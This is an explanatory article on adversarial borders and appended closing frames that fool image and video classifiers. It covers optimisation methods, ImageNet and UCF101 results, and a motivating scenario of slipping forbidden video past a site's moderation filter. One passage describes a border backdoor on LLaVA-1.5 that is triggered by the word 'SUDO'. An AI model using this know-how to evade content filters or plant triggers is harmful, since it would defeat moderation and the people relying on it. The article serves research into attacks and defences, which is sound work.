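# Adversarial borders: attacks that change image and video classification by adding a frame around the content

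## What an adversarial border is

An adversarial border is a strip of computed pixels along the edge of a picture or video that makes a classifier give a wrong answer without changing the scene inside it. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make such networks fail, and the border is one of many attacks that grew out of that finding. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as "adversarial framing". A two-page version, with the first two authors in reverse order, appeared in the student abstract track of the AAAI conference in July 2019. Later papers tend to cite this version, as Zajac, Zołna and colleagues (2019).

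One example is a photograph of a Boston bull, a small breed of dog. ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection to tell 1,000 kinds of thing apart, labels the photograph correctly. Adding a multicoloured border three pixels wide around the photograph changes the label to "maypole", even though the pixels of the dog stay the same. The same border also changes the labels for a gas pump, an elephant and a cat to "maypole".

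### From pixels to a wrong label

A digital colour picture is an array of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier turns these numbers into a probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to one. The symbol f_c(x) denotes the probability that the classifier f assigns to class c when it receives picture x. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

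Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is −log f_y(x), where f_y(x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y. The loss is about 0.01 when this probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

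An attacker can use the same method to raise the loss by keeping the weights fixed and changing the pixels. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each number in the picture. Repeatedly nudging the pixels in the direction that raises the loss usually produces a picture that the classifier gets wrong. For an adversarial border, the attacker changes only the pixels in the strip and keeps every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid picture. The strip around the dog had 8,172 numbers to adjust.

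### Two kinds of border

A covering border overwrites the outermost pixels of the picture, whose size stays the same. In the notation that Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used for small visible patches, the attacked picture is

```
x' = (1 - m) * x + m * b
```

Here x is the original picture, b holds the colours of the border, and m is a mask that is 1 in the outer W rows and columns and 0 everywhere else. The star means entry-by-entry multiplication. Where the mask is 0, the formula keeps the original pixel, and where it is 1, it replaces that pixel entirely with the border's.

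A surrounding border sits outside the picture, so the input grows:

```
x' = pad(x, W) + m * b
```

The padding step centers the h × w image on a canvas of size (h + 2W) × (w + 2W), with zeros in the margin. The mask and the border now have the size of this canvas, and the mask is 1 only on the margin. Żołna and colleagues point out that most modern convolutional networks accept inputs of various sizes. A classifier with a fixed input size needs a resizing step, which weakens the attack by an amount that depends on the order of the steps.

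Papers on both kinds of border describe the content as unaltered, but this is literally true only of a surrounding border, where cropping W pixels from each side restores the original exactly. A covering border destroys the outer W pixels on every side, and nobody can recover them from the attacked picture. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022), which uses covering borders, makes the weaker claim that the border does not cover features of the correct class. That is plausible for most photographs, because the subject rarely sits entirely within two or three pixels of the edge, but it would fail for a picture whose identifying detail lies there.

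Both kinds are visible as a thin strip of coloured noise, so the attack depends on viewers not minding it.

The number of pixels under the attacker's control follows from subtracting one rectangle from another. A surrounding border has (h + 2W)(w + 2W) − hw = 2W(h + w + 2W) pixels, and a covering border has 2W(h + w − 2W). For a 224 × 224 picture this gives:

| Width W | Surrounding border | Share of enlarged picture | Covering border | Share of picture |
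|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1.8% | 892 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 1,808 | 3.5% | 1,776 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 2,724 | 5.1% | 2,652 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 3,648 | 6.8% | 3,520 | 7.0% |

The two kinds of border differ by 8W² pixels, all at the corners. Croce and colleagues give 1,176 pixels for a covering border of width 2, evidently a typo for 1,776; their figure for width 3 agrees with the formula. These widths are in pixels at the classifier's input resolution, so a width of 4 corresponds to about 19 pixels on a picture 1,080 pixels high.

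### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. An attack that uses them is a white-box attack, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an attack by someone with full knowledge of the system. Few real attackers have that knowledge. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

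A query-only attacker has no access to the model's weights and can only submit pictures and read the output, which may include a score for each class or, in the harder case, only the final label. The attacker has to estimate the gradient from many outputs, or try random changes and keep those that help, so the attack's efficiency is measured by the number of queries it needs. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the border on a surrogate model of their own and hope that it transfers to the target model. Żołna and colleagues rely on this possibility when they call the white-box setting realistic. Their argument depends on borders transferring between models, but they don't test this and instead cite earlier work on other attacks.

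Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds when the highest-scoring class is anything other than the correct label y, so the attacker raises −log f_y(x'). A targeted attack succeeds only when the highest-scoring class is t, a class the attacker chose beforehand, so the attacker lowers −log f_t(x'). The border around the dog came from an untargeted attack, so "maypole" was a result of the optimisation and not a class the attacker chose.

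The remaining distinction is between a border computed separately for each picture and a universal border, which the attacker computes once and then puts around any picture. A border made for one picture can exploit that picture's peculiarities, while a universal border has to work on pictures that weren't used to compute it. Once a universal border has been computed, though, the attacker only has to paste it on. Success can be measured by how often the label changes or by how often the final label is correct, and the two measures can differ. Another photograph in the 2018 paper shows an ocarina, a small wind instrument, which the classifier had already mistaken for a loupe. With the border added, the classifier labeled it a maypole, so the label changed without adding an error.

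These choices can be made in any combination, so one border can be universal, targeted and query-only. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which combination the attack used.

### Earlier attacks

The first attacks on deep image classifiers changed the whole picture very faintly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were so slight that the paper's illustrations magnify them tenfold, yet adding them made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a whole row of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The researchers called the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation based on a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum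 of the pixel values. If each of n values shifts by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. When n is in the hundreds of thousands, imperceptible shifts add up to a large change in the score. The paper's fast gradient sign method applies this idea to real networks in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

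The same sum suggests why a border could work. Changing all 150,528 values of a picture by one brightness level out of 255 gives a total change of 150,528 levels. A covering border one pixel wide controls only 2,676 values but can push each one to either end of the scale. If each value can move an average of half the scale in the useful direction, the total is about 341,000 levels. This rough comparison assumes that the model gives pixels at the edge as much weight as the others, which may not be true.

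*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced an attack that adds the same faint pattern to every picture instead of computing a new one for each. A program built the pattern from 10,000 training pictures, taking them one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a picture's label, the program added the smallest adjustment that would change it, then trimmed the pattern back to a fixed maximum strength. Patterns built for six networks changed between 78% and 94% of the labels on 50,000 pictures that the program had not used.

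In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues used a visible attack instead of a faint one. They printed a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana, and the classifier's output changed from "banana" at 97% to "toaster" at 99%. To make the sticker work anywhere, they optimised it over random pictures, positions, sizes and rotations, a technique known as expectation over transformation. They justified a visible attack by arguing that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art. In January 2018, Karmon and colleagues used a smaller square, 42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 picture (about 2% of its area), and placed it near the corners to keep it off the main object.

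Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) had already surrounded a picture with optimised pixels for another purpose, in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They placed a 36 × 36 picture of white squares in the middle of a 299 × 299 input and optimised everything around it, nearly 99% of the area, to make an ImageNet classifier count the squares. Ten of the classifier's ordinary labels stood for the numbers one to ten, and the best networks were right more than 99.9% of the time. This is harder than causing an error. An adversarial border only has to shift the output towards a wrong class, whereas reprogramming has to change how the network processes the picture in the middle. They note that in a linear model the surrounding pixels could shift the output but could never change how the model processes the middle.

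The border of December 2018 combined the universality of the 2016 work with the visibility of the patches, and placed the attack where it covers none of the image content. A border four pixels wide was enough to reduce ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to about 0.1%. Whether a bordered image counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the common definition, a natural-looking input at a very small distance from a real one. A bordered image does not meet it, and if the border surrounds the original image, the distance is undefined because the two arrays differ in size. A bordered image does meet the broader definition that Elsayed and colleagues quote, an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake.

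Later papers use the edge of the image in other ways. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022) describes a learned border, 30 pixels wide, that helps an existing model with new classification tasks without changing the model. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (2023) describes an attack that also starts from the edge but is meant to be invisible to people.

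The most similar tests from 2026 use attacks of other shapes. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) made captioning models produce chosen sentences in 94–96% of attempts with one universal change to 7 of the 577 input patches, about 1.2% of the image. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin et al., 2026) includes 30 video classifiers and 14 attacks, none of them a border. Targeted attacks succeeded on roughly 50% to 77% of the correctly classified videos, depending on the model, so video classifiers as a class remain vulnerable.

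### Why anyone would want a border

Żołna and colleagues motivate the attack with the example of a video-sharing site that filters uploads automatically. Someone wants to get forbidden material past the filter's classifier while letting viewers see the whole video without distraction. A patch would hide part of the video, and a faint perturbation would alter all of it. A border leaves the video itself unchanged and can still fool the classifier, at least if the site passes the border on intact. Plinskiy and colleagues also give evading content moderation as a reason to test video classifiers.

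This scenario is hypothetical, and the 2018 paper tested research classifiers rather than a site's filter. The limited evidence on real evaders suggests that they use cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without optimising anything.

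## One border for every photograph: the ImageNet experiment of 2018

The maypole border came from an experiment in which Żołna and colleagues downloaded a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, computed one border for each width from one to four pixels, and put each border around photographs they had not used to compute it. They also trained borders to make the network predict chosen classes, and compared their results with those of the patch attacks of the time. They left both out of the two-page AAAI version, which has only the algorithm and the accuracy figures.

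### Training the border

The program begins with a random number u for every colour value in the border, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That makes 2,700 numbers for a border one pixel wide and 10,944 for one four pixels wide. Such numbers can be negative or larger than 1, so the program passes each one through the sigmoid function to get a valid colour value b:

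```
b = 1 / (1 + e^(-u))
```

The result always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change u by any amount without producing an invalid picture. A u of 0 gives 0.5, and a u of 4.6 gives 0.99. Karmon and colleagues had instead clipped any value outside the range to the nearest limit after each step. About two thirds of the border's values start between 0.27 and 0.73, so the first border is fairly muted noise, and any strong colours come from the training.

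The program then takes a batch of 32 training photographs, each resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and puts the same border around all of them. It runs the batch through the classifier and computes the average log-probability of the correct labels:

```
L(u) = (1/32) * sum over the batch of log f_y(x')
```

Here x' is a photograph with its border and y is its correct label. The program computes the gradient of L with respect to u and changes u to lower L, which makes the correct labels less probable. Because L is an average, the effect of a border change that helps the attack on one photograph but hurts it on the others mostly cancels out in L. The program therefore favors changes that work on many photographs at once, which is enough to make the border universal.

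Each update uses Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each number according to the recent size of its gradients. Training ran for five epochs, or five passes through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs. With 32 photographs per batch, that comes to about 200,000 updates for each border. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten every two epochs.

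Żołna and colleagues computed the border using only training photographs and measured every reported result on ImageNet's validation set, which holds 50,000 other photographs, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. A border with thousands of adjustable numbers could exploit chance features of the photographs used to compute it, but that can't explain its success on the validation set.

### What the border did to accuracy

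Without a border, ResNet-50 labelled 76.13% of the validation photographs correctly. Żołna and colleagues also measured its accuracy with the trained borders and with two untrained ones, one of random noise and one plain black.

| Border | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 3 | W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 72.99% | 72.9% | 72.39% | 72.34% |
| Random noise | 70.13% | 67.63% | 68.36% | 67.25% |
| Adversarial | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

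The classifier correctly labeled about 38,065 photographs without a border, 5,265 with a border one pixel wide, and 220 with a border two pixels wide. Borders of three and four pixels made little further difference because so few correct labels remained.

The last figure, 0.1%, is also the accuracy of a classifier that gives every photograph the same label, since each class makes up exactly one thousandth of the validation set. If a border makes the classifier label every photograph a maypole, the 50 photographs of real maypoles are still labelled correctly. Accuracy could fall below 0.1% only if the classifier mislabelled those too, so the results at three and four pixels are about as low as a border of this sort can produce.

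The untrained borders show how much accuracy the network loses without optimisation. Any surrounding border enlarges the input, here to between 226 and 232 pixels a side, and adds a straight artificial edge that ordinary photographs lack. Either change could confuse a network trained on pictures without borders. The black border makes both changes and lowers accuracy by three to four percentage points. The noise border also adds a busy, colourful texture and lowers accuracy by six to nine points. A trained border of the same width lowers it by 66 to 76 points, so nearly all of its effect comes from the particular arrangement of colours that the optimiser found.

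With noise borders, accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the border widens, and is slightly higher at three pixels than at two. Each noise border is a fixed pattern, and another random pattern might do slightly more or less harm, but this variation is far too small to affect the comparison with the trained border.

An untrained border with well-chosen content, such as strips cut from photographs of real maypoles, might do more harm than a border of noise. The border experiment has no control to test this, but Brown and colleagues ran a similar control for their toaster patch. A picture of a real toaster fooled the classifiers much less often than the optimised patch of the same size.

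### Aiming at a chosen class

An untargeted border could succeed just because one wrong class is unusually easy to trigger. To check this, Żołna and colleagues picked eight target classes at random and trained a targeted border four pixels wide for each. On average, the classifier assigned 99.66% of photographs to the target class, with a range of 99.15% to 99.98% across the eight targets.

So the attack doesn't depend on the maypole class. It is less certain how far this extends to the other classes, because eight is a small sample from 1,000. If 30% of all classes were harder than these, a random sample of eight would still miss all the harder ones about 6% of the time.

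A later experiment is evidence against such a large group of hard classes. Croce and colleagues trained universal targeted borders with full access to two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and an older design called VGG-16. The borders covered the outer six pixels of the image, and the researchers tested them on 5,000 unseen photographs for ten random target classes. The average success rate was 99.8% on the ResNet and 99.4% on the VGG. With an average of 99.8% over ten classes, none of the classes can be below 98% on the ResNet.

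This is the closest thing to an independent replication, and it needed much less data. Croce and colleagues computed each border from 200 photographs in 1,000 steps, whereas the 2018 experiment used the whole training set. The wider strip probably helped, because it covers 5,232 pixels, or 10.4% of the picture, compared with 3,648 for the four-pixel surrounding border. Even so, an attacker evidently doesn't need a million labelled photographs to make a border that works on new ones.

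Some targets become hard when the attacker can only query the model. In this version of the attack, borders aimed at "digital clock" succeeded on 99.8% of photographs with the ResNet, while those aimed at "colobus", a kind of monkey, succeeded on only 4.1%. The white-box average suggests that a good border exists even for "colobus" but is hard to find.

### Why so many maypoles

Żołna and colleagues noticed that their untargeted borders usually made the classifier label photographs as maypoles, which are tall poles with coloured ribbons that people hold as they dance around them. This happened across separate training runs. They guess that a maypole is so colourful that a border can easily resemble it.

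The loss function largely explains why the errors gather in a single class, which is a separate question from why that class is "maypole". A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. When the optimiser lowers log f_y, it pushes the correct class's score down in proportion to 1 − f_y and each wrong class's score up in proportion to that class's current probability. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "maypole" and 0.1 for "loupe". The push on "maypole" is then three times as strong as the push on "loupe", and if it succeeds, the next push will favour "maypole" even more. Because the same border is used on every photograph, a class that gains a small lead on many of them tends to keep gaining.

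The same formula also has a drawback for the attacker. When the classifier is 99% sure of the correct label, the push on that label's score is only 0.01, but the push is close to 1 on a photograph that the classifier already gets badly wrong. Much of the training effort therefore goes to photographs on which the border already succeeds. This may matter little for a four-pixel border, but a different loss might have brought accuracy below 10.53% for a one-pixel border.

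None of this explains why the maypole gets the early lead, but colour is a reasonable guess. Karmon and colleagues saw something similar in their patches, many of which looked like small versions of the target, with fur, eyes or a recognisable outline. They also found some targets much easier than others. When the target was "baseball", the classifier gave that class an average score above 0.9 for most kinds of photograph, while "volcano" rarely got above 0.3. They suggested that small patches are better at imitating objects with a distinctive local pattern, like the stitching on a ball, than objects defined by their overall shape. A strip three pixels wide has even less room for shape, and thin bands of bright colour are among the few things it can show.

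The guess is still untested. Training an untargeted border in shades of grey could test it, since the errors should gather in some other class if colour is the reason. Resemblance to something colourful may determine which wrong class an untargeted border produces, but a border can succeed without it, because targeted borders can reach randomly picked classes almost every time.

### Are borders better than patches?

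Żołna and colleagues compared their results with the only two universal patch attacks they knew of, the LaVAN patches of Karmon and colleagues and the Adversarial Patch of Brown and colleagues. They acknowledged that differences in shape and position made a direct comparison hard. Setting those differences aside, they concluded that the border seemed more effective for the share of the picture it uses, though the figures behind that conclusion come from quite different experiments.

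| | Żołna and colleagues | Karmon and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Five ImageNet models, singly and together |
| Position | Always the edge | Trained at random positions, tested in one corner | Random position, size and rotation |
| Test photographs | 50,000 | 100 | 400 for each patch size |
| Targeted success | 99.66% with about 7% of the picture | 74.1% with 2% | About 90% with 10% |
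| Untargeted result | Accuracy of 10.53% with 1.8% | 78.9% of labels changed with 2% | None |

Area is the easiest part to compare, since a LaVAN patch and a border one pixel wide cover nearly the same share of the picture. Żołna and colleagues also chose the LaVAN results fairly. Their border is limited to valid pixel values, so they compared it with LaVAN patches made under the same limit. Karmon and colleagues had also made patches with values outside that range, which hit the target more often, 89% of the time.

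The untargeted results for the border and the patch use different measures. The one-pixel border's 10.53% is the share of photographs labeled correctly after the attack, while the patch's 78.9% is the share whose label changed, whether or not the original label was right. At most 5,265 of the 38,065 originally correct labels stayed correct with the border, so it changed at least 86% of them, somewhat more than the patch's 79%. The patch left 21.1% of all labels unchanged, so accuracy under the patch was probably 16 to 21%, depending on how many of those labels were right originally. Żołna and colleagues inferred that this accuracy was higher than 10.53%, which looks correct.

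But the border was trained only to cause errors, while Karmon and colleagues trained their patches to produce a particular class and counted the changed labels as a by-product. A patch trained only to cause errors might well have changed more of them. There are targeted results for both attacks, but the border's 99.66% comes from a strip that takes up more than three times the patch's share of the picture. There is no targeted result for a border one pixel wide, which a fair comparison with LaVAN would require.

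Position matters even more. Karmon and colleagues moved each universal patch to a new random place at every training step, so the same patch had to work anywhere. Brown and colleagues' sticker also had to work at different sizes and angles. A border always has the same position, size and orientation, so the optimiser can fit it to exactly that placement. This can be a large advantage. When Karmon and colleagues made patches for one picture and one position, shifting a patch by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence.

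The patches were also trained much less. Karmon and colleagues used 100 photographs and stopped as soon as the target's probability had stayed at 0.9 or more for 30 steps in a row, which produces a patch that works but not necessarily the best one possible. Żołna and colleagues trained for about 200,000 updates.

Croce and colleagues later removed most of these differences by training patches and borders with the same method, on the same two classifiers, for the same ten targets. Their patches had to work at random positions and measured 50 × 50 pixels. That is 5% of the picture, less than half the area of their six-pixel borders. With full access to the model, the patches succeeded on 99.6% of unseen photographs with the VGG and 94.9% with the ResNet, and the borders succeeded on 99.4% and 99.8%.

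A patch with half as many pixels as the border and no fixed position did as well as the border on the VGG and fell five points short of it on the ResNet. These results don't support the idea that a border is more effective per pixel, at least for targeted attacks. They also suggest that much of the gap in the 2018 comparison came from how the patches were trained and tested. It is still unclear whether very thin borders beat patches of equal area when the only aim is to cause errors. The border's clearer advantage, and the original motivation for it, is that it hides nothing in the picture.

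### Other models

The 2018 accuracy figures come from one image classifier with one set of weights, which the attacker had. The experiment included no defences, and resizing was the only processing tested on the bordered photographs before classification. The paper's video results also come from a single classifier whose weights the attacker had. Żołna and colleagues don't report how much the accuracy varied between training runs, but the drops are large enough to leave little doubt about the main result.

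The experiment of Croce and colleagues extends the 2018 result to VGG-16. Like ResNet-50, VGG-16 is a convolutional network, which classifies a picture by moving small filters across it. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, and let every square exchange information with every other from the first layer on. With squares of that size, a thin border covering the edge of a 224 × 224 picture would touch 52 of the 196 squares. This design gives no obvious reason to think a border would be harmless, but results from convolutional networks don't establish whether the attack works on transformers.

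*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* contains a partial test, with an attack that changes the edge pixels only slightly. On a vision transformer trained to distinguish 200 classes, the attack succeeded on about 99% of the pictures that the model had classified correctly, using a strip less than five pixels wide. The paper's explanation is that a large number of classes makes the model easier to confuse. However, the attack computes its changes separately for each picture, which is easier than finding one border for all of them.

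The closest later test of a universal border used a model that gives written answers to questions about pictures. In *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5, which joins a language model to the image-reading part of CLIP, an earlier system. They meant the border to have no effect unless the user's question contained the word "SUDO", and then to make the model answer "I want to destroy the whole world together". They computed each border in 500 steps from 40 or 80 pictures with questions, then tested it on 200 others.

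With borders six or eight pixels wide, the model produced the exact sentence in 72.5% to 100% of cases across three collections of pictures. In one collection, with 80 training examples, the wider border did worse, and the rate fell from 90% at six pixels to 72.5% at eight. This attack is in one respect harder than the ImageNet experiment, because the border has to make the model produce a whole sentence on cue and otherwise leave its answers unchanged. But a word in the question also helps the attack, so its success rates are little guide to how often a border alone would make such a model name the wrong object.

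There appears to be no published test of a universal border on an image classifier or a vision-language model released in 2025 or 2026.

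## Borders and added closing frames on video

To attack a video classifier without changing the original pixels, someone can add a border around every frame or add whole frames at the end. Żołna and colleagues used a border in the same 2018 paper as their ImageNet experiment. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) hid the attack in a closing message such as "thanks for watching".

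### How a clip classifier reads video

The classifier in the border experiment was a 3D version of ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network related to ResNet-50. Its input was a clip of 16 consecutive video frames, each resized to 112 × 112 pixels. Each clip contained 602,112 numbers, four times as many as a 224 × 224 photograph.

Each filter in a convolutional network computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. In a 3D network, the filter also covers several consecutive video frames, so the sum can depend on how a pixel changes over time. For example, a filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 for the same pixel in three consecutive video frames outputs 0 if the pixel stays the same and a large value if it suddenly brightens. Such filters respond to movement, which helps the network tell apart actions that look alike in a still picture.

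Żołna and colleagues put the same border around all 16 video frames. A border four pixels wide takes up 29,696 pixels of the clip, but the optimiser has only 1,856 pixels to colour, or 5,568 numbers, because each one repeats 16 times. The gradient for a border pixel is the sum of the gradients at that spot in all 16 video frames:

```
gradient for b = g_1 + g_2 + ... + g_16
```

Here b is one colour value in the border, and g_t is the gradient at its position in video frame t. This sum favours colours that work throughout the clip, just as the average over photographs favours a border that works on many of them.

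A separate border for each video frame would give the attacker 16 times as many numbers to adjust and would probably make a stronger attack. But its colours would change many times a second, and Żołna and colleagues wanted to avoid a flicker that could distract viewers. With a constant border, the attacker also doesn't need to know where in the video the classifier will start its clip, because any 16 consecutive video frames carry the same border.

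However, a constant border can't directly trigger filters that respond only to change. The filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 0 for every border pixel, whatever its colour. An attacker who accepts some flicker can use those filters. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021), in *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks*, fooled several video classifiers with a flickering change that people may not notice in some cases. They also made a universal version that needs no synchronisation with the video.

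### The border on UCF101

Żołna and colleagues tested the border on UCF101, a collection of 13,320 YouTube clips that each show one of 101 actions, such as surfing or playing an instrument. They used the same method as for photographs, including the separate validation set, but trained the border for 60 epochs instead of five, with a learning rate that started at 0.03 and fell to 30% of its previous value every 15 epochs.

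The classifier labelled 85.95% of the validation videos correctly without a border.

| | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 3 | W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of enlarged picture | 3.5% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 12.9% |
| Accuracy with black border | 84.94% | 84.73% | 84.75% | 84.59% |
| Accuracy with random noise | 82.57% | 80.53% | 81.11% | 79.74% |
| Accuracy with adversarial border | 65.77% | 22.12% | 9.45% | 2.05% |

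Untrained borders reduce accuracy even less on video than on ImageNet. A black border lowers it by about one percentage point and a noise border by three to six, while the trained border lowers it by 20 points when one pixel wide and 84 when four pixels wide. As with photographs, the effect comes almost entirely from the optimised colours.

The trained border is still clearly weaker on video than on ImageNet, even though it covers a larger share of the picture. A four-pixel border around a 112-pixel video image takes up about 13% of the enlarged picture, compared with 6.8% around a 224-pixel photograph. Scaled to a video 1,080 pixels high, it would be about 39 pixels thick. The classifier still labels 2.05% of the bordered videos correctly, about twice what it would get by giving every video the same label. On ImageNet, the four-pixel border reduced accuracy to the level of giving every image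 the same label.

The gap is much larger when the borders take up equal shares of the picture. At 3.5%, accuracy is 65.77% on UCF101 and 0.44% on ImageNet. At 6.8%, it is 22.12% on UCF101 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The video frames are smaller, so a border covering the same share of the picture is half as many pixels wide and has less room for patterns that a filter could respond to. The constant border also has no movement, which may matter more to a network trained to recognise actions. UCF101 has about a tenth as many classes as ImageNet, so the border has fewer wrong classes to push the network towards. The video border probably also had far less training. If the training set is about 70% of the collection and each epoch uses one clip per video, 60 epochs come to roughly 17,500 updates, compared with 200,000 on ImageNet. Training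 a border on single UCF101 frames, with an image classifier of the same resolution, would separate the effect of time from the other differences, but the paper doesn't include this test.

### Hiding the attack in the closing video frames

Chen and colleagues observed that viewers expect a video to end with a title card, so they added a few black frames with the words "thanks for watching" to the end and perturbed only those frames. In their example, the classifier labels a bench-press video correctly when the plain card follows it, but labels the whole video "surfing" when the card carries a faint computed pattern.

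If the original clip is x_1 to x_T, the plain closing card is d, and e_1 to e_k are the changes to its k copies, the attacked video is

```
x' = (x_1, ..., x_T, d + e_1, ..., d + e_k)
```

The program then looks for the changes that minimise

```
λ * max|e| + log f_y(x')
```

The first term penalises the largest change to any pixel value, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to fooling the classifier. The penalty is needed because the pattern must be faint enough that the closing card still looks like a closing card. A border has no such penalty because viewers can see it anyway. The second term falls as the probability of the correct label y falls, as in the training of a border.

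For a universal attack, the program replaces the second term with a weighted sum over many videos, all with the same closing pattern. For a targeted attack, it uses the targeted loss, −log f_t(x'), instead.

Chen and colleagues attacked six classifiers on UCF101 and on HMDB-51, a collection of 6,849 clips of 51 actions. Four of the classifiers, I3D-ResNet, I3D-Inception, C3D and ResNet3D, use 3D filters. P3D approximates these by filtering first across the picture and then across time. CNN+LSTM runs an image network on each video frame separately, then passes the results in sequence to a second network that keeps a running memory. Each attacked input had 28 video frames. Two were closing cards in attacks on one video at a time, and apparently four were in the other tests, so the attacker controlled about 7% or 14% of the pixels.

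The main measure was the fooling rate, the share of correctly classified videos that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also ran an attack that spreads a faint perturbation over the clip itself. These are the results on UCF101:

| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | One video at a time, closing cards | Universal, closing cards | Universal, clip itself | Targeted, closing cards | Targeted, clip itself |
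|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D-ResNet | 57.7% | 100% | 98.1% | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| I3D-Inception | 94.9% | 99.5% | 69.3% | 2.6% | 27.4% | 84.6% |
| CNN+LSTM | 34.5% | 100% | 47.1% | 18.1% | 53.2% | 61.6% |
| C3D | 50.9% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 83.8% | 97.9% |
| ResNet3D | 83.7% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 45.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| P3D | 58.8% | 100% | 98.4% | 20.7% | 97.8% | 98.0% |

When the attack computes a new pattern for each video, the added closing frames fool every classifier at least 95% of the time. Perturbing the clip itself works about as well but requires a stronger pattern. On P3D, for example, the average change per pixel is ten times larger.

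Several of these classifiers get only a third or half of the videos right, which may make them easy to fool. But low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet3D was also easy to fool and has an accuracy of 83.7%.

#### One closing card for every video

The universal results are closer to the border experiment. The largest gap is on P3D, where a single closing pattern fools the classifier on 98.4% of videos and a single pattern over the clip itself fools it on 20.7%. Part of this gap may come from strength, since the closing pattern was more than twice as strong per pixel. The comparison on HMDB-51 is fairer because the two patterns for P3D had nearly equal strength there. The closing pattern fooled P3D on 97.4% of those videos and the pattern over the clip on 46.9%, which suggests that the closing pattern has an advantage on this classifier that strength doesn't explain.

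On HMDB-51, the closing cards did worse than the clip pattern on CNN+LSTM, fooling 45.7% of videos compared with 69.6%. On I3D-Inception, closing cards with one pattern for all videos fooled just 2.3% of them, although the same classifier had failed on every video when the program computed a separate pattern for each.

In the table, one pattern for all videos does slightly better on C3D and ResNet3D than a pattern tailored to each video, even though tailoring should make the task easier. Strength also explains this result, since the universal patterns were about 9 and 13 times as strong, respectively. They also apparently used twice as many closing cards.

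Chen and colleagues think the closing cards work well because they are the same in every video. When the program perturbs the clip itself, the gradients from different videos point in different directions and partly cancel out. A common closing card should make the gradients more similar. Chen and colleagues illustrate this idea with a diagram but don't measure whether it happens. The same argument would apply to a border, which is also identical around every input.

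A more serious doubt is how universal these patterns are. Chen and colleagues don't describe a separate set of videos for computing them, and they set the maximum number of steps at ten times the number of test videos. If they computed the patterns from the same videos they used to measure the fooling rates, those rates overstate how well the patterns would work on new videos. The border results don't have this problem, because the test videos weren't used to train the border. The four-pixel border left at most 2.05 of the original 85.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it fooled at least 97.6% of the videos that had been classified correctly.

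#### Choosing the wrong answer

Targeted attacks were less reliable, even with a separate pattern for each video. Chen and colleagues picked five target classes in each collection and, for each target, tried to get one video from every other class classified as that target. On UCF101, the closing frames nearly always succeeded against I3D-ResNet, ResNet3D and P3D. Against I3D-Inception, they succeeded only 27.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for perturbing the clip itself.

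Their explanation is that reaching one particular class requires a particular direction of change, which an attack limited to the closing cards may not be able to produce. This is plausible, since the closing cards can't alter the action itself. However, the pattern on the closing cards was only about a third as strong as the one on the clip, so a stronger pattern might have narrowed the gap.

#### Where the card goes and what it looks like

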